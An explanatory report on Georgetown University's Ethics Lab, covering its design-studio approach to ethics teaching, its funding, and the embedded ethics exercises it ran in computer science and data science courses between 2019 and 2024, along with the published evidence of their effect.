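# Technology and AI ethics teaching by Georgetown University's Ethics Lab

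## What Ethics Lab is and how it designs its teaching

Ethics Lab is a team of philosophers and designers at Georgetown University, a Jesuit university in Washington, DC. Maggie Little, a philosopher who works on bioethics, data ethics and the structure of moral theory, founded and directs it. The Lab runs semester-long ethics courses on subjects such as data and artificial intelligence. It also contributes to courses taught by others. A professor of chemistry, programming or public policy gives up part of a class, and the Lab's staff help fill it with an exercise made for that course. Teaching ethics inside a non-philosophy course, with exercises tied to its syllabus, is called embedded ethics.

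The Lab's teaching is part of a wider change in how universities teach ethics to technical students. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in computing away from lessons on professional codes of conduct and risk management. Georgetown's version came out of bioethics. The Lab is an offshoot of the university's Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which was asking moral questions about medical research as early as 1972, according to *Ethics labs, ivory towers, and the philosophy of change* (2020), an article in the student magazine The Georgetown Voice. The Institute still counts the Lab among its programmes. Maggie Little holds a chair in philosophy and is a senior research scholar at the Institute, which she used to direct. Her official biography, Ethics Lab's *Maggie Little*, lists among her achievements as director a series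 of experimental undergraduate courses that borrowed the methods of the design studio.

### From the bioethics studio to technology

Little taught one of those experimental classes with Ann Pendleton-Jullian, an architect and visiting professor. Eleven undergraduates, from fields as far apart as global health and linguistics, worked in teams on medical error and responsibility for it. The teachers explained the choice of topic in a column for The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, arguing that most avoidable error comes from badly coordinated systems in which even careful people make mistakes, and only a little from incompetent doctors. The policy question of how to cut errors and still hold someone accountable is therefore tied to the philosophical question of when blame makes sense if the system makes it hard to be good. An approach that works for legal liability will miss the culture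 of shame that keeps physicians from apologising.

The teachers had what they called a "hunch" that design could help make progress on such problems where the usual approaches had stalled. So the students learned to diagram as well as to analyse policy, and they sketched ideas with art pencils and software in a new room in Healy Hall named EthicsLab. The teachers promised to document the course and show the projects, but did not mention comparing the results with those of an ordinary bioethics class.

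In a design school, a studio is a course in which students make things and defend them in front of critics. The Lab adopted nearly all of this format. Its students made tangible objects and submitted them to juries of outside experts several times a semester, according to Georgetown University's *Ethics Lab*, and their teachers urged them to fail early and in public. The courses included Bioethics and the Moral Imagination and The University as a Design Problem. One experiment joined three classes from three disciplines to test whether the studio could work on a larger scale. This was a reasonable concern because having two professors for eleven students is expensive.

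Accounts differ on when Ethics Lab was founded. The Voice gives 2012, the year to which the university also dates the first classes, but Ethics Lab gave 2014 on a page it last edited in August 2020. The classes probably came before the organisation. The Lab also describes a three-year experimental or "sandboxing" phase in which it developed its approach to courses.

The new courses that followed were Bioethics, Data Ethics, and Social Media & Divided Democracy, so two of the three were already about technology. Ethics Lab later credited Elizabeth Edenberg, a political philosopher who was then its Senior Ethicist, with a key part in developing those two. In 2019 the Lab began working in the computer science department through a grant led by the Mozilla Foundation. It later helped develop Georgetown's undergraduate programmes in Technology, Ethics, and Society. The Lab also continued to cover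 health and the environment, and the courses it announced for fall 2024 included one on AI and health and an introduction to environmental ethics.

### Staff, money and current status

Postdoctoral fellows in philosophy have done much of the teaching. Alicia Patterson and Jason Farr both taught Social Media & Democracy, Patterson also worked on the computer science exercises, and Joel de Lara taught Data Ethics. The Lab hired Julie Sayo in 2021 and Akshaya Narayanan in 2023, both to faculty posts in "Design & Creative Pedagogy". It has also brought in professors from elsewhere in the university. The first Faculty Fellows came from philosophy, theology, disability studies, and a graduate programme in communication and technology. They met the team for monthly 90-minute workshops, which Ethics Lab called "jam sessions".

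Ethics Lab's *Our Team*, which the Lab revised in January 2026, now lists only three people: Little as founder and director, de Lara as assistant professor of philosophy, and Farr as senior fellow. None of them has a design title, and the list includes no postdoctoral fellows. The Lab may still borrow designers from other parts of Georgetown, but the phrase "philosophers and designers" describes how it has worked more than who is on its current team list.

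Ethics Lab was therefore active at the start of 2026, with Little in charge. The last course announcement on its website is for fall 2024. Its latest news item, from February 2025, is about international guidance that it developed with Georgetown's Center for Innovation in Global Health on using big data and AI in public health work on HIV. The lack of newer posts is poor evidence that the Lab has closed, and its staff list is more recent than either item.

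Ethics Lab's funding has always been precarious. Its *Translating Ethics Into Action* lists the Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Schmidt Futures and Mozilla as funding partners. The Georgetown Voice found that past donors included venture capitalists and Facebook's chief financial officer. Little told the magazine that "it's all soft money", meaning gifts that the Lab has to keep raising. Karen Stohr, another Georgetown philosopher, thought it good on the whole that someone was paying for research on the ethics of data and AI, but she warned that money shapes which questions get funded, even when nobody means it to. No one in the article pointed to a course that a donor had distorted, but donors have clearly determined which parts of the teaching could go ahead, beginning with the embedded work.

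### The Engaging Ethics Initiative

The Lab's embedded teaching started with a pilot called the Engaging Ethics Initiative. Paul Tagliabue, the former commissioner of the National Football League, and Chandler Tagliabue paid for it. Faculty across Georgetown's main campus could apply for funding if they had run into ethical concerns in their courses that seemed to need more attention. A Lab team then worked with each of them on exercises for the course.

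The professor came to the Lab with a problem already in mind, so the Lab did not have to persuade a reluctant department that its subject had an ethical side. But this also means the pilot reached teachers who were already interested, so its successes are weak evidence of how it would work with teachers who were not.

Ethics Lab's *Embedded Ethics Program* lists 23 widely varied courses under the initiative, including Environmental Chemistry, Introduction to Health Data Science & Analytics, International Comparative Privacy & Surveillance, Global Innovation Strategy, Sexual Politics in the Arab World, and a writing course for tutors at the university's Writing Center. By August 2020 the Lab counted more than 30 faculty partners and 650 students across all its embedded work, or about 22 students per partner, roughly one seminar each.

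A later gift, the Ruesch donation, supported a module on disability ethics. The Lab piloted it in a bioethics course and hoped to use it in various other courses, as Little explained in The Hoya's *New disability ethics module piloted in bioethics course*.

### How an exercise gets made

For example, in spring 2022 Kyla Fullenwider taught Design for Democracy, a course in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Her students worked in groups on problems facing democratic institutions, such as how to build media literacy tools or how the federal government could use social media to inform people.

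The faculty partner and the Lab start by choosing a point in the syllabus. Fullenwider already had one in mind. In earlier years, she had asked students to map their stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests a technology or policy affects, whether or not they use it, but only late in the course and at a high level. With the Lab, she moved the exercise to before the groups began looking for solutions. She said in Ethics Lab's *"Design for Democracy" students interrogate relationships of power, vulnerability, and trust* that she wanted students to think about who feels the effects of a problem and who holds power over it while the answers could still guide their research.

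The partners then look for the ethical question that the course material already contains. Here it was easy to find, because a group that sets out to improve government messaging has to decide whose trust it is trying to win and who loses if the effort goes wrong. The question is harder to find in a programming class. For the Lab's first visit to Ray Essick's Advanced Programming course, the team designed what it called a "surfacing exercise", in which students looked for the ethical implications of basic programming terms.

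The Lab then designed an exercise for Fullenwider's projects. It adapted stakeholder mapping, a technique it had plenty of experience with and calls "mapping the moral landscape". Students identified the actors involved in their problem and worked through its effects on institutions, communities and individuals. In other settings the Lab has used empathy maps, a design tool that charts what a particular person thinks, feels, says and does. Edenberg and her colleague Jonathan Healey led business ethics teachers through one at a conference in Switzerland in 2018.

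Lab staff run the session, often jointly with the course's own professor. Essick and Edenberg, for example, co-led the programming class, and Ethics Lab's *Students Reflect on Programming Concepts* presents that first session as the framework for two more later in the semester. In a joint session, the professor can answer technical questions beyond the philosopher's expertise, and the philosopher can help with ethical ones.

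Ethics Lab and the computer science department were still refining and testing their approach after two semesters, as they reported in the Lab's *Strengthening Connections Between Ethics & Computer Science at Georgetown*. By 2022 the Lab was also adapting some exercises for other universities and asking the teachers who tried them for feedback. This is a harder test than another semester at Georgetown, because the people who designed an exercise may not be there to help if it goes wrong.

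### Why join ethical theory to design?

The Lab calls its general method "translational ethics". The phrase echoes translational medicine, which brings laboratory findings to patients. The Lab similarly aims to bring moral philosophy to people who have a decision to make. To help people from different disciplines work together on complex, emerging ethical problems, the method combines ethical theory with design thinking, the practice of making rough versions early and changing them after criticism.

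The argument rests largely on the problems being new. If an established theory already settled a question, students could read the theory and apply it. Ethics Lab maintains that technology has outpaced ethical understanding, and that progress requires help in building new frameworks as well as consulting old ones. A group still needs theory to tell a wrong from a mere inconvenience, but when the problem is new, it also needs a way to begin before it knows which distinctions matter. In their column on the medical error class, Little said she sees "a four-square logic diagram" in her head, while Pendleton-Jullian's contribution was "You have permission to not know what you are doing." They found that the two habits converged when they worked on very complex topics, which they did mostly on napkins.

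Each technique adds something that reading and discussion tend to leave out. A student can write a good paper on privacy without mentioning the people who appear in a database but never use it. That omission is easier to spot on a map, where it leaves an empty space. Sketching a system forces students to decide details that a paragraph can leave vague, such as who sees the data first. The Lab, which reported using 68,357 Post-it notes in its first three years, also has groups sort sticky notes into clusters. Members have to say why two notes belong together, and may then discover that they disagree.

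In Ethics Lab's *Team Profile*, a 2022 interview, Patterson said she had come from a discipline that centres on papers and dialogue. She valued the Lab for treating creativity as a central method of learning, not only a way to keep students awake, and thought this expanded who counts as a stakeholder. She also saw a change when students had to go beyond identifying a problem and ask, "okay, how might we do this?"

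That question assumes the thing should be done. The Voice raised the same worry about the technology industry, where companies mostly ask ethicists to repair a product and seldom ask whether it should exist. A classroom exercise that always ends in a redesign could teach students the same habit. Fullenwider's timing partly addresses this, because students who map the people at risk before they start on solutions have a chance to conclude that a project is a bad idea. Whether they reach that conclusion depends on whether the worksheet leaves room for it.

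### The module and the full course

In the Lab's embedded work, a module is one class session plus any related preparation, worksheet or homework. The main advantage of modules is that they reach students who would never sign up for an ethics course. These students discuss an ethical question in the same week that they learn the technique that raises it, with a professor whose technical judgement they already trust. The Lab also sees modules as the way to teach ethics at scale. It argued in 2020 that one ethics class is not enough to form a socially responsible outlook, and that ethics has to run through a student's whole major.

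A module of an hour or so gives students enough time to notice an ethical problem and argue about it, but hardly enough to read two moral theories and work out where they differ. Several sessions in one course, as in Essick's, give them more time, but it is still limited. A module also depends on an invitation, so it can end if the instructor changes or the syllabus gets too crowded.

In a full course, the Lab controls the syllabus. Students can read philosophy at length, make something, hear it criticised and revise it, a studio process that a single visit cannot reproduce. The Lab can also create courses on new subjects quickly because it works as a team outside the usual departmental structure. But a full course reaches only those who enrol, and a computer science student whose timetable is full may be taught ethics only through the modules.

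## Ethics modules in computer science courses

Ethics Lab's modules in computer science began with a grant competition. Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge in October 2018 to bring ethics into existing undergraduate computing courses. In 2019 they chose 17 projects for the first stage, including one from Georgetown under Nitin Vaidya, who chaired its computer science department. According to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*, each winner could receive up to $150,000 to develop and pilot its ideas. The funders did not announce the size of Georgetown's award, but it was probably close to the maximum, since Omidyar Network put the total at $2.47 million, an average of about $145,000 per project.

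A second stage of grants offered up to $200,000 to spread the most promising work, and Georgetown also won funding in this stage to test its exercises with teachers at other universities. The grant period had ended by November 2022, when the first grantees met to compare results.

The money covered three courses: Introduction to Algorithms with Cal Newport, Introduction to Artificial Intelligence with Mark Maloof, and Advanced Programming with Ray Essick. The plan was to hold several sessions in each course over a semester.

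| Semester | Course | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2019 | Advanced Programming | Six programming terms; the hiring exercise; data sharing and consent |
| Fall 2019 | Introduction to Artificial Intelligence | Critique of an existing AI tool; a college admissions algorithm; design of a new AI tool |
| Spring 2020 | Introduction to Algorithms | What makes a good algorithm (14 January); a session during the unit on average-case complexity (28 January) |
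| Spring 2020 | Advanced Programming | Whether computer science is value neutral; critique of an interface (online); contact-tracing apps (online) |
| Fall 2020 | Advanced Programming | How values enter software; the hiring exercise, revised; accessibility; contact tracing and consent, revised |

The fall 2019 dates are partly inferred, because the Lab's accounts of those sessions are undated. Georgetown University had announced a start that fall, and one of the sessions followed a Thanksgiving assignment.

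Ethics work counted for a small part of the grade. A semester's ethics homework carried about as much weight as one programming assignment, and instructors graded it only for completion, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Working Across Disciplines*, a guide for teachers with a section on Georgetown. Nobody graded students' work in the sessions. The final exam included an ethics question, which the computing faculty graded.

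According to the same guide, a philosopher and a computer scientist taught together so that students would see that ethics is not something to hand off at the end of a design process. But Maggie Little also hoped that the computing professors would eventually teach the ethics material on their own. That would make the modules cheaper to sustain, but it would remove the partnership that students were supposed to notice.

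### The hiring exercise

The second Advanced Programming session of fall 2019 began with a scenario in which a job applicant submits a résumé to a company through an online recruiting site. Working in pairs, students drew a sequence diagram of the process. Software designers use these diagrams to show which party sends what to whom, and in what order. Each party has a vertical line, and arrows between the lines stand for messages, with the earliest at the top. A bare version needs only four arrows. The employer sends an advertisement to the site, the site shows it to the applicant, the applicant sends back a résumé, and the site forwards it to the employer.

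Essick and Edenberg then asked what each party wanted and worried about. Ethics Lab's *Students Explore Network Maps* lists several answers. An applicant wants her application to get priority, wants to know which job requirements are essential, and does not want the site to filter her out before she sees the advertisement. The four-arrow diagram hides this last concern because the arrow from site to applicant looks like simple delivery, when the site also filters who receives the advertisement. Students also asked how a system might rank candidates, whether an applicant's professional contacts should affect its recommendations, and whether interviewers and the human resources department should see the same data. They expanded their diagrams to serve the parties whose interests they had decided to put first.

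The second half of the class covered bias and who should be responsible for preventing it. One student argued that applicants should have the fewest responsibilities, beyond giving accurate information, because they have the least power. Another wanted employers to assess skills and fit first and leave résumés until the end, but a classmate doubted that this would work with many applicants. Another suggestion was to standardise résumés enough to reveal little about a person's ethnicity, race or home region. The pairs then went back to their diagrams, marked where responsibility should lie and added new technical requirements.

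That last step turns an ethical demand into something a programmer can build. For example, the demand that employers judge people on their skills before anything else is hard to check as a sentence in a company policy. On the diagram, it can become a rule about order, with the site holding the résumé until the employer has returned a skills score. The call for standardised résumés can become a rule about content, with fields for qualifications and none for a name or address. If interviewers and human resources should see different things, the single line for "employer" has to split in two, with separate messages to each. These are illustrations built from the students' proposals, but they show that the diagram is useful because a tester can look at the messages and see whether the system obeys the rule.

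Students also had to choose whose demand to meet, because adding an arrow to the diagram could not satisfy both the applicants and the employer. Holding back résumés protects applicants from a hasty first impression, but it makes the employer spend more time on every candidate it would otherwise have rejected at a glance.

A sequence diagram, however, shows the messages between parties but very little of what happens inside one of them, which is where a ranking algorithm runs. The fall 2020 version of the exercise, called Networked Systems, gave more attention to these internal processes. Essick taught it with Patterson, using a fictional platform called Linked Recruiter. Students had to consider what would happen if the platform offered to rank résumés for employers by their apparent strength. Ethics Lab's *Ethics in the Details* reports that they quickly saw that such a ranking could act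 as a proxy for inequalities of race, class and gender. Deleting the applicant's name from a message would not solve that problem. In this version, students also had to treat the platform as a party with interests of its own.

Essick gave a practical reason for doing this early in a project. Other programs come to depend on a system's API, the fixed set of requests through which they communicate with it. He told the class that a team can still break things and rebuild if it finds a bad decision after settling the API, but that institutional interests get "a lot stronger once designs are set in place".

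### Words with two meanings

The surfacing exercise on programming terms came one session before the hiring exercise. Students took six terms from the syllabus ("private", "public", "protected", "hidden", "promise" and "trusted") and compared their meanings in programming with their meanings elsewhere. In many programming languages, for example, marking data as private stops other parts of the program from using it directly, but it does not mean that the person it describes would want it kept secret or that the company's staff cannot read it. Students drew their examples of the ordinary meanings from census data, non-disclosure agreements, copyright law and child-proofing a home.

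Small groups then imagined how programming would look if the technical terms worked more the way people outside the field expect. They reconsidered who should have access to "private" fields and how a system might limit who could edit them. As with the diagram, the discussion had to end in a change to the software. The conversation also covered trust and documentation, and Essick recalled the comment "You are not expected to understand this," which early Unix programmers left in their source code.

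Newport's algorithms course opened with a related exercise on 14 January 2020. Each student listed what makes an algorithm good, and small groups sorted the answers into scientific, legal, ethical and social considerations. The groups then asked which considerations mattered most to the computer scientist designing the algorithm, to the individuals whose data it uses, and to society.

"Safety" came up from all three points of view, in several senses. Newport reminded the class that in computer science it is a technical term for a well-defined property of an algorithm. An algorithm can have that property and still put people at risk. Edenberg pointed out that the ordinary sense is ambiguous too, since something that makes one person safer may harm society. "Bias" also had more than one meaning. Ethics Lab's *What Makes a Good Algorithm?* reports that several students used it for discrimination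 or social injustice, while another noted that an algorithm can be biased in the sense of inaccurate, and do damage, without discriminating against anyone. The distinction matters to programmers because the two problems need different fixes. Better measurement may correct an inaccurate prediction, but a system that accurately predicts whom a prejudiced employer would hire needs to predict something else.

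### Choosing what an algorithm is for

Maloof's AI course addressed the choice of target. For its first session in fall 2019, students each picked an AI tool and studied its aims and drawbacks. In class they sorted the published criticisms by the part of the system at fault, such as its design, input data, labels or outputs. They then discussed what computer scientists owed the people affected. Their remedies included paying users for their data and improving training data, although Maloof warned that the latter does not always work.

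In the second session, pairs of students designed an algorithm to help Georgetown's admissions office. They had to state its objective, decide how much of the process it should handle, and choose and rank the applicant attributes it would consider. Ethics Lab's *Students Discuss Algorithm Design* records three quite different objectives. Some students wanted to narrow a large pool quickly, one group wanted to give rejected candidates a second look, and others wanted to find the strongest applicants within each geographic or demographic group. A program that did one of these jobs well could be useless for the others.

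The exercise teaches students to distinguish between what is easy to encode and what is fair to use. Students were comfortable giving the algorithm grades and test scores but wary of letting it judge grit or open-mindedness. Maloof replied that the numbers are less straightforward than they look, since people in wealthier postal areas tend to have higher SAT scores. Even an exact score can therefore carry a social advantage into the algorithm's result.

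In the last session, students designed AI tools for social problems of their choice and criticised one another's designs. The Lab's homework worksheet combined ethical and technical questions, and students had to state the tool's objective, define key terms and list the traits the algorithm would use. One proposed tool would predict who is at risk of homelessness, but classmates saw that lenders could use the same prediction to turn people away. Another was a chatbot for students whose teachers were unavailable, which raised the worry that teachers would rely on it too much.

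The Lab says that the admissions session encouraged students to consider when not to use a new technology. The final assignment gave them less room to do so, because it asked how an AI tool might help with a problem they had already chosen. But it did prompt the bluntest objection in any of the three courses, when a student pointed to the gap between responsible programming and the limits of an entry-level job. According to Ethics Lab's *Students Envision an AI Tool*, classmates replied that a programmer can still attend to the effects of her work and seek out people with relevant expertise. Edenberg added that raising questions can gradually change a company's culture. That advice is reasonable for someone whose manager is willing to listen, but it doesn't address what a junior programmer should do if the manager refuses.

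### Consent, at home and under pressure

Essick's classes covered consent in three successive semesters, with a harder exercise each time. In fall 2019, students took home over Thanksgiving a fictional form from a partnership between government and business, which requested personal data ranging from routine to highly intrusive. They had to talk to other people about what they would share and with whom, partly to keep the students from assuming that everyone had the same preferences as they did. One student's interviewee distrusted companies because they profit from selling data, while a classmate thought government was the greater threat because it can use force.

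Some students thought a company can do little more than state its terms clearly and expect people to read them. Edenberg answered that real consent needs an "ability to do otherwise that's more than in name only". Someone who clicks "accept" on software her employer requires has opted in, but if she had no practical way to refuse, she hasn't really consented.

By the end of spring 2020, the pandemic had provided a better case: contact-tracing apps, which use phone data to find people who have been near an infected person. Students interviewed two people from outside the course about the apps. Many in the class were willing to share data about their proximity to others for the sake of public health. One interviewee was so afraid of the disease that he wanted the app to be compulsory and to collect a wide range of data. Several students trusted government more than companies with such information,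 which led one student to distinguish trust in government generally from trust in a particular administration.

The class also looked for features that would address this worry. Edenberg and Mark Hanin, a postdoctoral fellow, suggested a sunset provision, a fixed point at which the app stops collecting and using data. Essick asked for "provable responsibility". Ethics Lab's *CS Students Explore the Ethics of Contact Tracing Apps* describes this as documentation showing what keeps the data safe, and strictly enforced rules on when anyone may look at it. Both proposals give users something to check, so they do not have to rely on a developer's good intentions.

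The fall 2020 version dealt directly with pressure to use the app. A university requires it before students may return to campus, and a car factory requires it of its workers. Ethics Lab's *Complicating Consent* notes that the first case had a real model in Albion College, which had introduced an app that tracked students' locations without letting them opt out. Patterson asked whether a worker has a real choice if refusing means losing the job. A sunset provision does not settle that question, since it limits what the app does later but does not change the worker's position today. This makes the factory philosophically the best of the three cases. However, the interviews may have become less revealing, because students now spoke to their peers, who probably differ from them less than the people they met over Thanksgiving.

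### Inclusive HCI

The exercise now called Inclusive HCI grew out of the second Advanced Programming session of spring 2020, which the pandemic had moved online. HCI stands for human-computer interaction, the study and design of how people use software. The session took place before Essick taught interface design, so that students would already have ethical questions about the technical material when they reached it.

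For homework, each student chose a website or app and marked up screenshots with criticisms. The instructors read these in advance and built the session around them. Many students had noticed that settings were hard to find, which in effect lets the company choose them for users. Others could not tell what data a site was tracking. Edenberg and Hanin connected this to the "transparency paradox", the difficulty of describing a complicated practice both accurately and comprehensibly. One student proposed that if a company cannot easily explain what it does with someone's data, that may be reason enough to stop. Another, who had looked at the McDonald's app, found that tracking gave him better information about nearby restaurants.

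The later exercise took its theme from the comments on accessibility. Poor choices of colour and font size can needlessly exclude older or visually impaired people. But Ethics Lab's *Ethical Critique of Human-Computer Interfaces* also describes a student who grew up abroad, where online payment was not secure and the post was less reliable, so Amazon was effectively inaccessible to him. His case shows that people can be unable to use a service even when they can operate its interface.

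A fall 2020 session covered accessibility again. One student said afterwards that in at least ten years of using Wikipedia, they had never considered how someone with a visual impairment would navigate the site. The exercise's stated aim is to dispel "the myth of the universal user", the assumption that one imagined person can represent all users.

### From a question to a premise

The first Advanced Programming session of spring 2020 was about whether computer science is value neutral. On the neutral view, software is "just a tool", and any praise or blame belongs to the people who use it. Edenberg and Hanin went through reasons for believing this, then gave students worksheets designed to make them reconsider.

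The worksheets began with examples unrelated to computers. Some students said it would make little sense to blame an avalanche for destroying a ski resort. Another replied that climate change may make avalanches more likely, so humans may bear some responsibility. Edenberg used this to explain the role of agency, since people, unlike avalanches, have minds and some control over what they do. The class next discussed guns and wheelchairs. People design both for a purpose, so a designer might be accountable if the purpose is harmful, and Essick observed that this moves responsibility away from the user. The class then turned to software, using the Tesla Model 3's dashboard as the example. In Ethics Lab's *Exploring Values in Computer Science*, students worry that replacing knobs with on-screen menus makes it harder to adjust the temperature while watching the road, and then suggest safer and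 more accessible designs.

That fall, Essick and the Lab dropped the opening question of whether computer science is value neutral and revised the session to examine how and why it is not. Students in the first year's pilots had liked concrete cases and wanted the ethics tied more closely to the technical material. The new cases included a car touchscreen, old software reused in a new medical device, and the review of a colleague's code.

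The Lab's staff had held this view from the start. *Hidden Values*, an outline by Little, Edenberg and colleagues of a workshop for the 2019 Mozilla Festival, called algorithm designs an expression of values "however neutral they may seem". The view is also a common starting point in the field. Doore and colleagues hold that all computing projects carry values, and that students need methods for examining the assumptions behind a design.

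The revision gave students more time to go into detail. In Ethics Lab's *Uncovering Ethical Concerns in Programming*, students discussing the medical device asked whether anyone had tested the old software on a wide enough range of patients. A group working on the Tesla thought that police might mistake its screen for a mounted phone or laptop and pull the driver over, a risk they connected with police brutality. A class would be unlikely to get that far in an hour on avalanches. The spring students also needed little persuading, because they had suspected from the beginning that values came into their work somewhere.

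But "not value neutral" can mean several things. A student might agree that design choices help some people and hurt others, and that designers must answer for harms they could foresee, but still deny that a program itself contains values, because only people have them. Comparing an avalanche with a gun and a wheelchair helps students distinguish these claims. In a session that starts from the conclusion, a sceptic has no obvious place to object, and the other students can agree without knowing exactly what they have agreed to. Asking "how and why" partly addresses these problems if the instructor presses the point.

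For a programming course with four ethics sessions, the change still seems right. Students can use the skill of spotting an untested group of patients in their next project. However, the avalanche worksheet would have made good homework, and would have kept the question in the course while taking little class time.

### What other teachers can use

Ethics Lab's *Responsible CS exercise "Inclusive HCI" now available!* offers only one exercise from the grant for download, Inclusive HCI, in a version revised after trials at two other institutions. It consists of an individual homework assignment and a group activity for class. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Inclusive HCI Exercise* (2023), it should help students with philosophical questions about inclusive design, and one of its wider goals is to get them asking better questions more often. It is a sensible exercise to release first because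 any course that covers interfaces can use it, and students can practise on websites they already use.

The Lab held back Networked Systems for more revision and testing at Georgetown when it released Inclusive HCI, and promised to share it later. Mozilla Foundation's *Georgetown University*, an index of the university's contributions to the foundation's teaching playbook, lists only Inclusive HCI and the guide to working across disciplines. A teacher who wants the hiring exercise can rebuild much of it from the Lab's published accounts, which give the three parties, the order of the tasks and many of the students' answers. She would have to write her own worksheet and, without a philosopher to teach with, prepare for the arguments about responsibility herself.

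## Later modules in data science and graduate teaching, and the evidence of effect

Ethics Lab lists seven computer science courses that have used its exercises. The Mozilla grant covered three of them. The others are Introduction to Python, Data Privacy, and two courses taught by Lisa Singh, a computer science professor who became an Ethics Lab Fellow. Through Singh's courses, Introduction to Data Science for undergraduates and Data Analytics for graduate students, the Lab shifted its attention from how a program behaves to how a researcher handles information about people.

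### Charting the decisions in a study

Jason Farr and Joel de Lara began with two assumptions they had noticed among data scientists: that their work is objective, and that worrying about harm is somebody else's job. They distinguished malicious intent from unintended effects, and harm to individuals from harm to groups or society.

The undergraduates then examined Facebook's 2014 emotional contagion study. Researchers had altered users' newsfeeds to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts would lead people to write more posts of the same kind. Students drew a timeline of the study and marked the ethical questions Facebook would have faced at each stage.

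Ethics Lab's undated *From “just” data scientists to data scientists for justice* lists some of what they found. Facebook's data use policy differed from the rules of the review boards that approve university research on people, and it was doubtful that users had consented. The researchers' inferences might be less accurate for people with different language skills, and some of the charts could mislead. The timeline is useful because consent, the study's best-known problem, could easily take up the whole hour. Even if every user had agreed to take part, the researchers could have misread the posts of people writing in a second language.

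The graduate students did a similar exercise on their own data projects, examining decisions they had already made and those still to come. This is harder than criticising Facebook, because it is uncomfortable to find fault with a dataset after spending weeks cleaning it. One group was comparing access to broadband across demographic groups, including rural and urban residents. The group explained to the class why broadband matters and which opportunities people lose without it, which is a good reason to do the project but offers little guidance on how to do it. A more searching question would be whether a household has "access" if a provider serves its street at a price it cannot afford, because the answer changes who is counted as disadvantaged.

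### Ethics on the research poster

Singh also directs the Massive Data Institute, a research centre in Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy. Its Scholars programme places undergraduate and graduate students on data science and policy projects. The institute and the Lab ran a pilot in the programme, apparently in 2023–24, judging by the participating students' graduation years.

The Lab met the scholars early on to work out the ethical considerations in each project, and held another session towards the end of the semester. It also offered office hours, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt School’s Massive Data Institute and Georgetown’s Ethics Lab partner*. The scholars discussed case studies and wrote questions about their own research. They then added an "ethical considerations" section to the posters presenting their findings.

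In *MDI Scholars Program Partners With Ethics Lab*, McDonald describes two of the projects. Alicia Gopal was using tax data to study how government and nonprofit programmes affect wages, and her questions included who files taxes. That question is both statistical and ethical, because people with very low incomes often do not have to file, so a study based on tax returns could miss some of the people the programmes are meant to help. Bernardo Medeiros was working on predictions of forced migration and worried about how bad actors might use them. More complete data would help with Gopal's problem but could make Medeiros's worse, because a more accurate forecast is also more useful to someone who wants to harm migrants.

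Little praised the "increase in sophistication of their drafts from beginning to end", which is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison in any account of the Lab's embedded teaching. The students wrote early and late versions of the same text, so an outside reader could have scored them without knowing which was which. Without such a check, the evidence of improvement is the impression of someone who helped run the sessions, and students' drafts usually get better over a semester anyway. Little and Singh were pleased enough to plan an expansion and look for grants to fund it.

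### Objective or informative?

Of the courses taught by other teachers, the Lab was most closely involved in Data and the Politics of Evidence, a graduate course in communication and technology taught by visiting professor danah boyd. The course examined how organisations use data and algorithms, with particular attention to US federal statistics. Alicia Patterson worked on exercises for it every week. Judging by the order of the Lab's posts, the course ran in spring 2022.

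One exercise compared two projects that document evictions. Eviction Lab, a research group at Princeton, compiles court records, while the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project is a collective that also gathers tenants' stories. Small groups placed each project's sources on a grid with axes for objectivity and informativeness. They wrote down their criteria for each quality only afterward. Ethics Lab quotes Patterson's example of local interviews, which may not meet the usual standard of objectivity but can give a rich account of evictions in a community.

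The advantage of sorting first, rather than starting with a definition, is that students have to explain judgements they have already made. A group that ranked court records highest for objectivity might discover that by "objective" it meant "standardised". But standardised records can still be incomplete, since they don't include tenants who leave under pressure before the landlord goes to court.

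In 2020 the Lab also used its methods in workshops on AI and ethics for people starting careers in government. The workshops were for fellows from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, TechCongress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Lab held one on 6 March, before the series moved online because of the pandemic. Georgetown University's *GEOU Embedding Ethics for Career Training in the Governance of AI* (2020) reports that about 35 fellows were invited, but gives no attendance figure.

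### How many students took part

The published figures cover different courses and periods. Georgetown University's *Ethics to Become Key Part of Georgetown Computer Science Curriculum* gives the earliest, from the pilot before the Mozilla grant. The later figures come from the Lab and from Mozilla.

| Students | What the figure covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 350 | 25 classes in the Engaging Ethics Initiative | 2017–2019 | Georgetown University |
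| Over 200 | Three computer science courses in the grant's first stage | 2019–20 | Ethics Lab |
| Over 650 | All embedded work, with more than 30 faculty partners | By August 2020 | Ethics Lab |
| Nearly 400 | Students who took the grant's computer science courses | By November 2022 | Mozilla Foundation |

Adding these figures together would probably count some students more than once. The 650 figure covers all the embedded work, so it presumably includes most or all of the students in the first two rows, and Mozilla's 400 presumably includes the 200 from the first stage. Mozilla also counts students who took the courses, some of whom may not have attended the ethics sessions.

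Figures like these are rough. Mozilla credits its first group of grantees with more than 15,000 students altogether, but credits the University of California, Berkeley, alone with 20,000. Georgetown's total is closer to that of Colby and Bowdoin Colleges, whose joint project reached 464 students in nine courses.

### What the first-day survey can show

The only survey percentages the Lab has published for these modules come from Ray Essick's Advanced Programming course in fall 2020. On the first day of class, 85% of students agreed or strongly agreed that computer scientists have a duty to consider the social impact of their work, but 48% also agreed or strongly agreed that they have done their job if their program works and is maintainable. The Lab thought it could deepen students' understanding of ethical complexities and their sense of responsibility.

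If the same students answered both questions, at least 33% agreed with both statements, because the two percentages add up to 133. The overlap could be as high as 48%, if everyone who agreed with the second statement also agreed with the first.

These students' answers may have been consistent. Someone might think of social impact as a citizen's duty that goes beyond the job, or might say that a program that harms people does not "work". The second question is more useful than the first because it asks whether responsibility is part of the job or an addition to it. It also leaves more room for improvement. On the first question, 85% already agreed that the duty exists, so even an excellent course could not raise that figure much.

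The survey cannot show the modules' effect, because the students answered it before the semester's first ethics session. Repeating it in December would have shown whether their answers changed, but not whether the modules caused the change, since the students were also taking other courses and living through a pandemic in which contact-tracing apps were in the news. The Lab would also have needed to survey a similar class without the modules.

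### Feedback and trials at other universities

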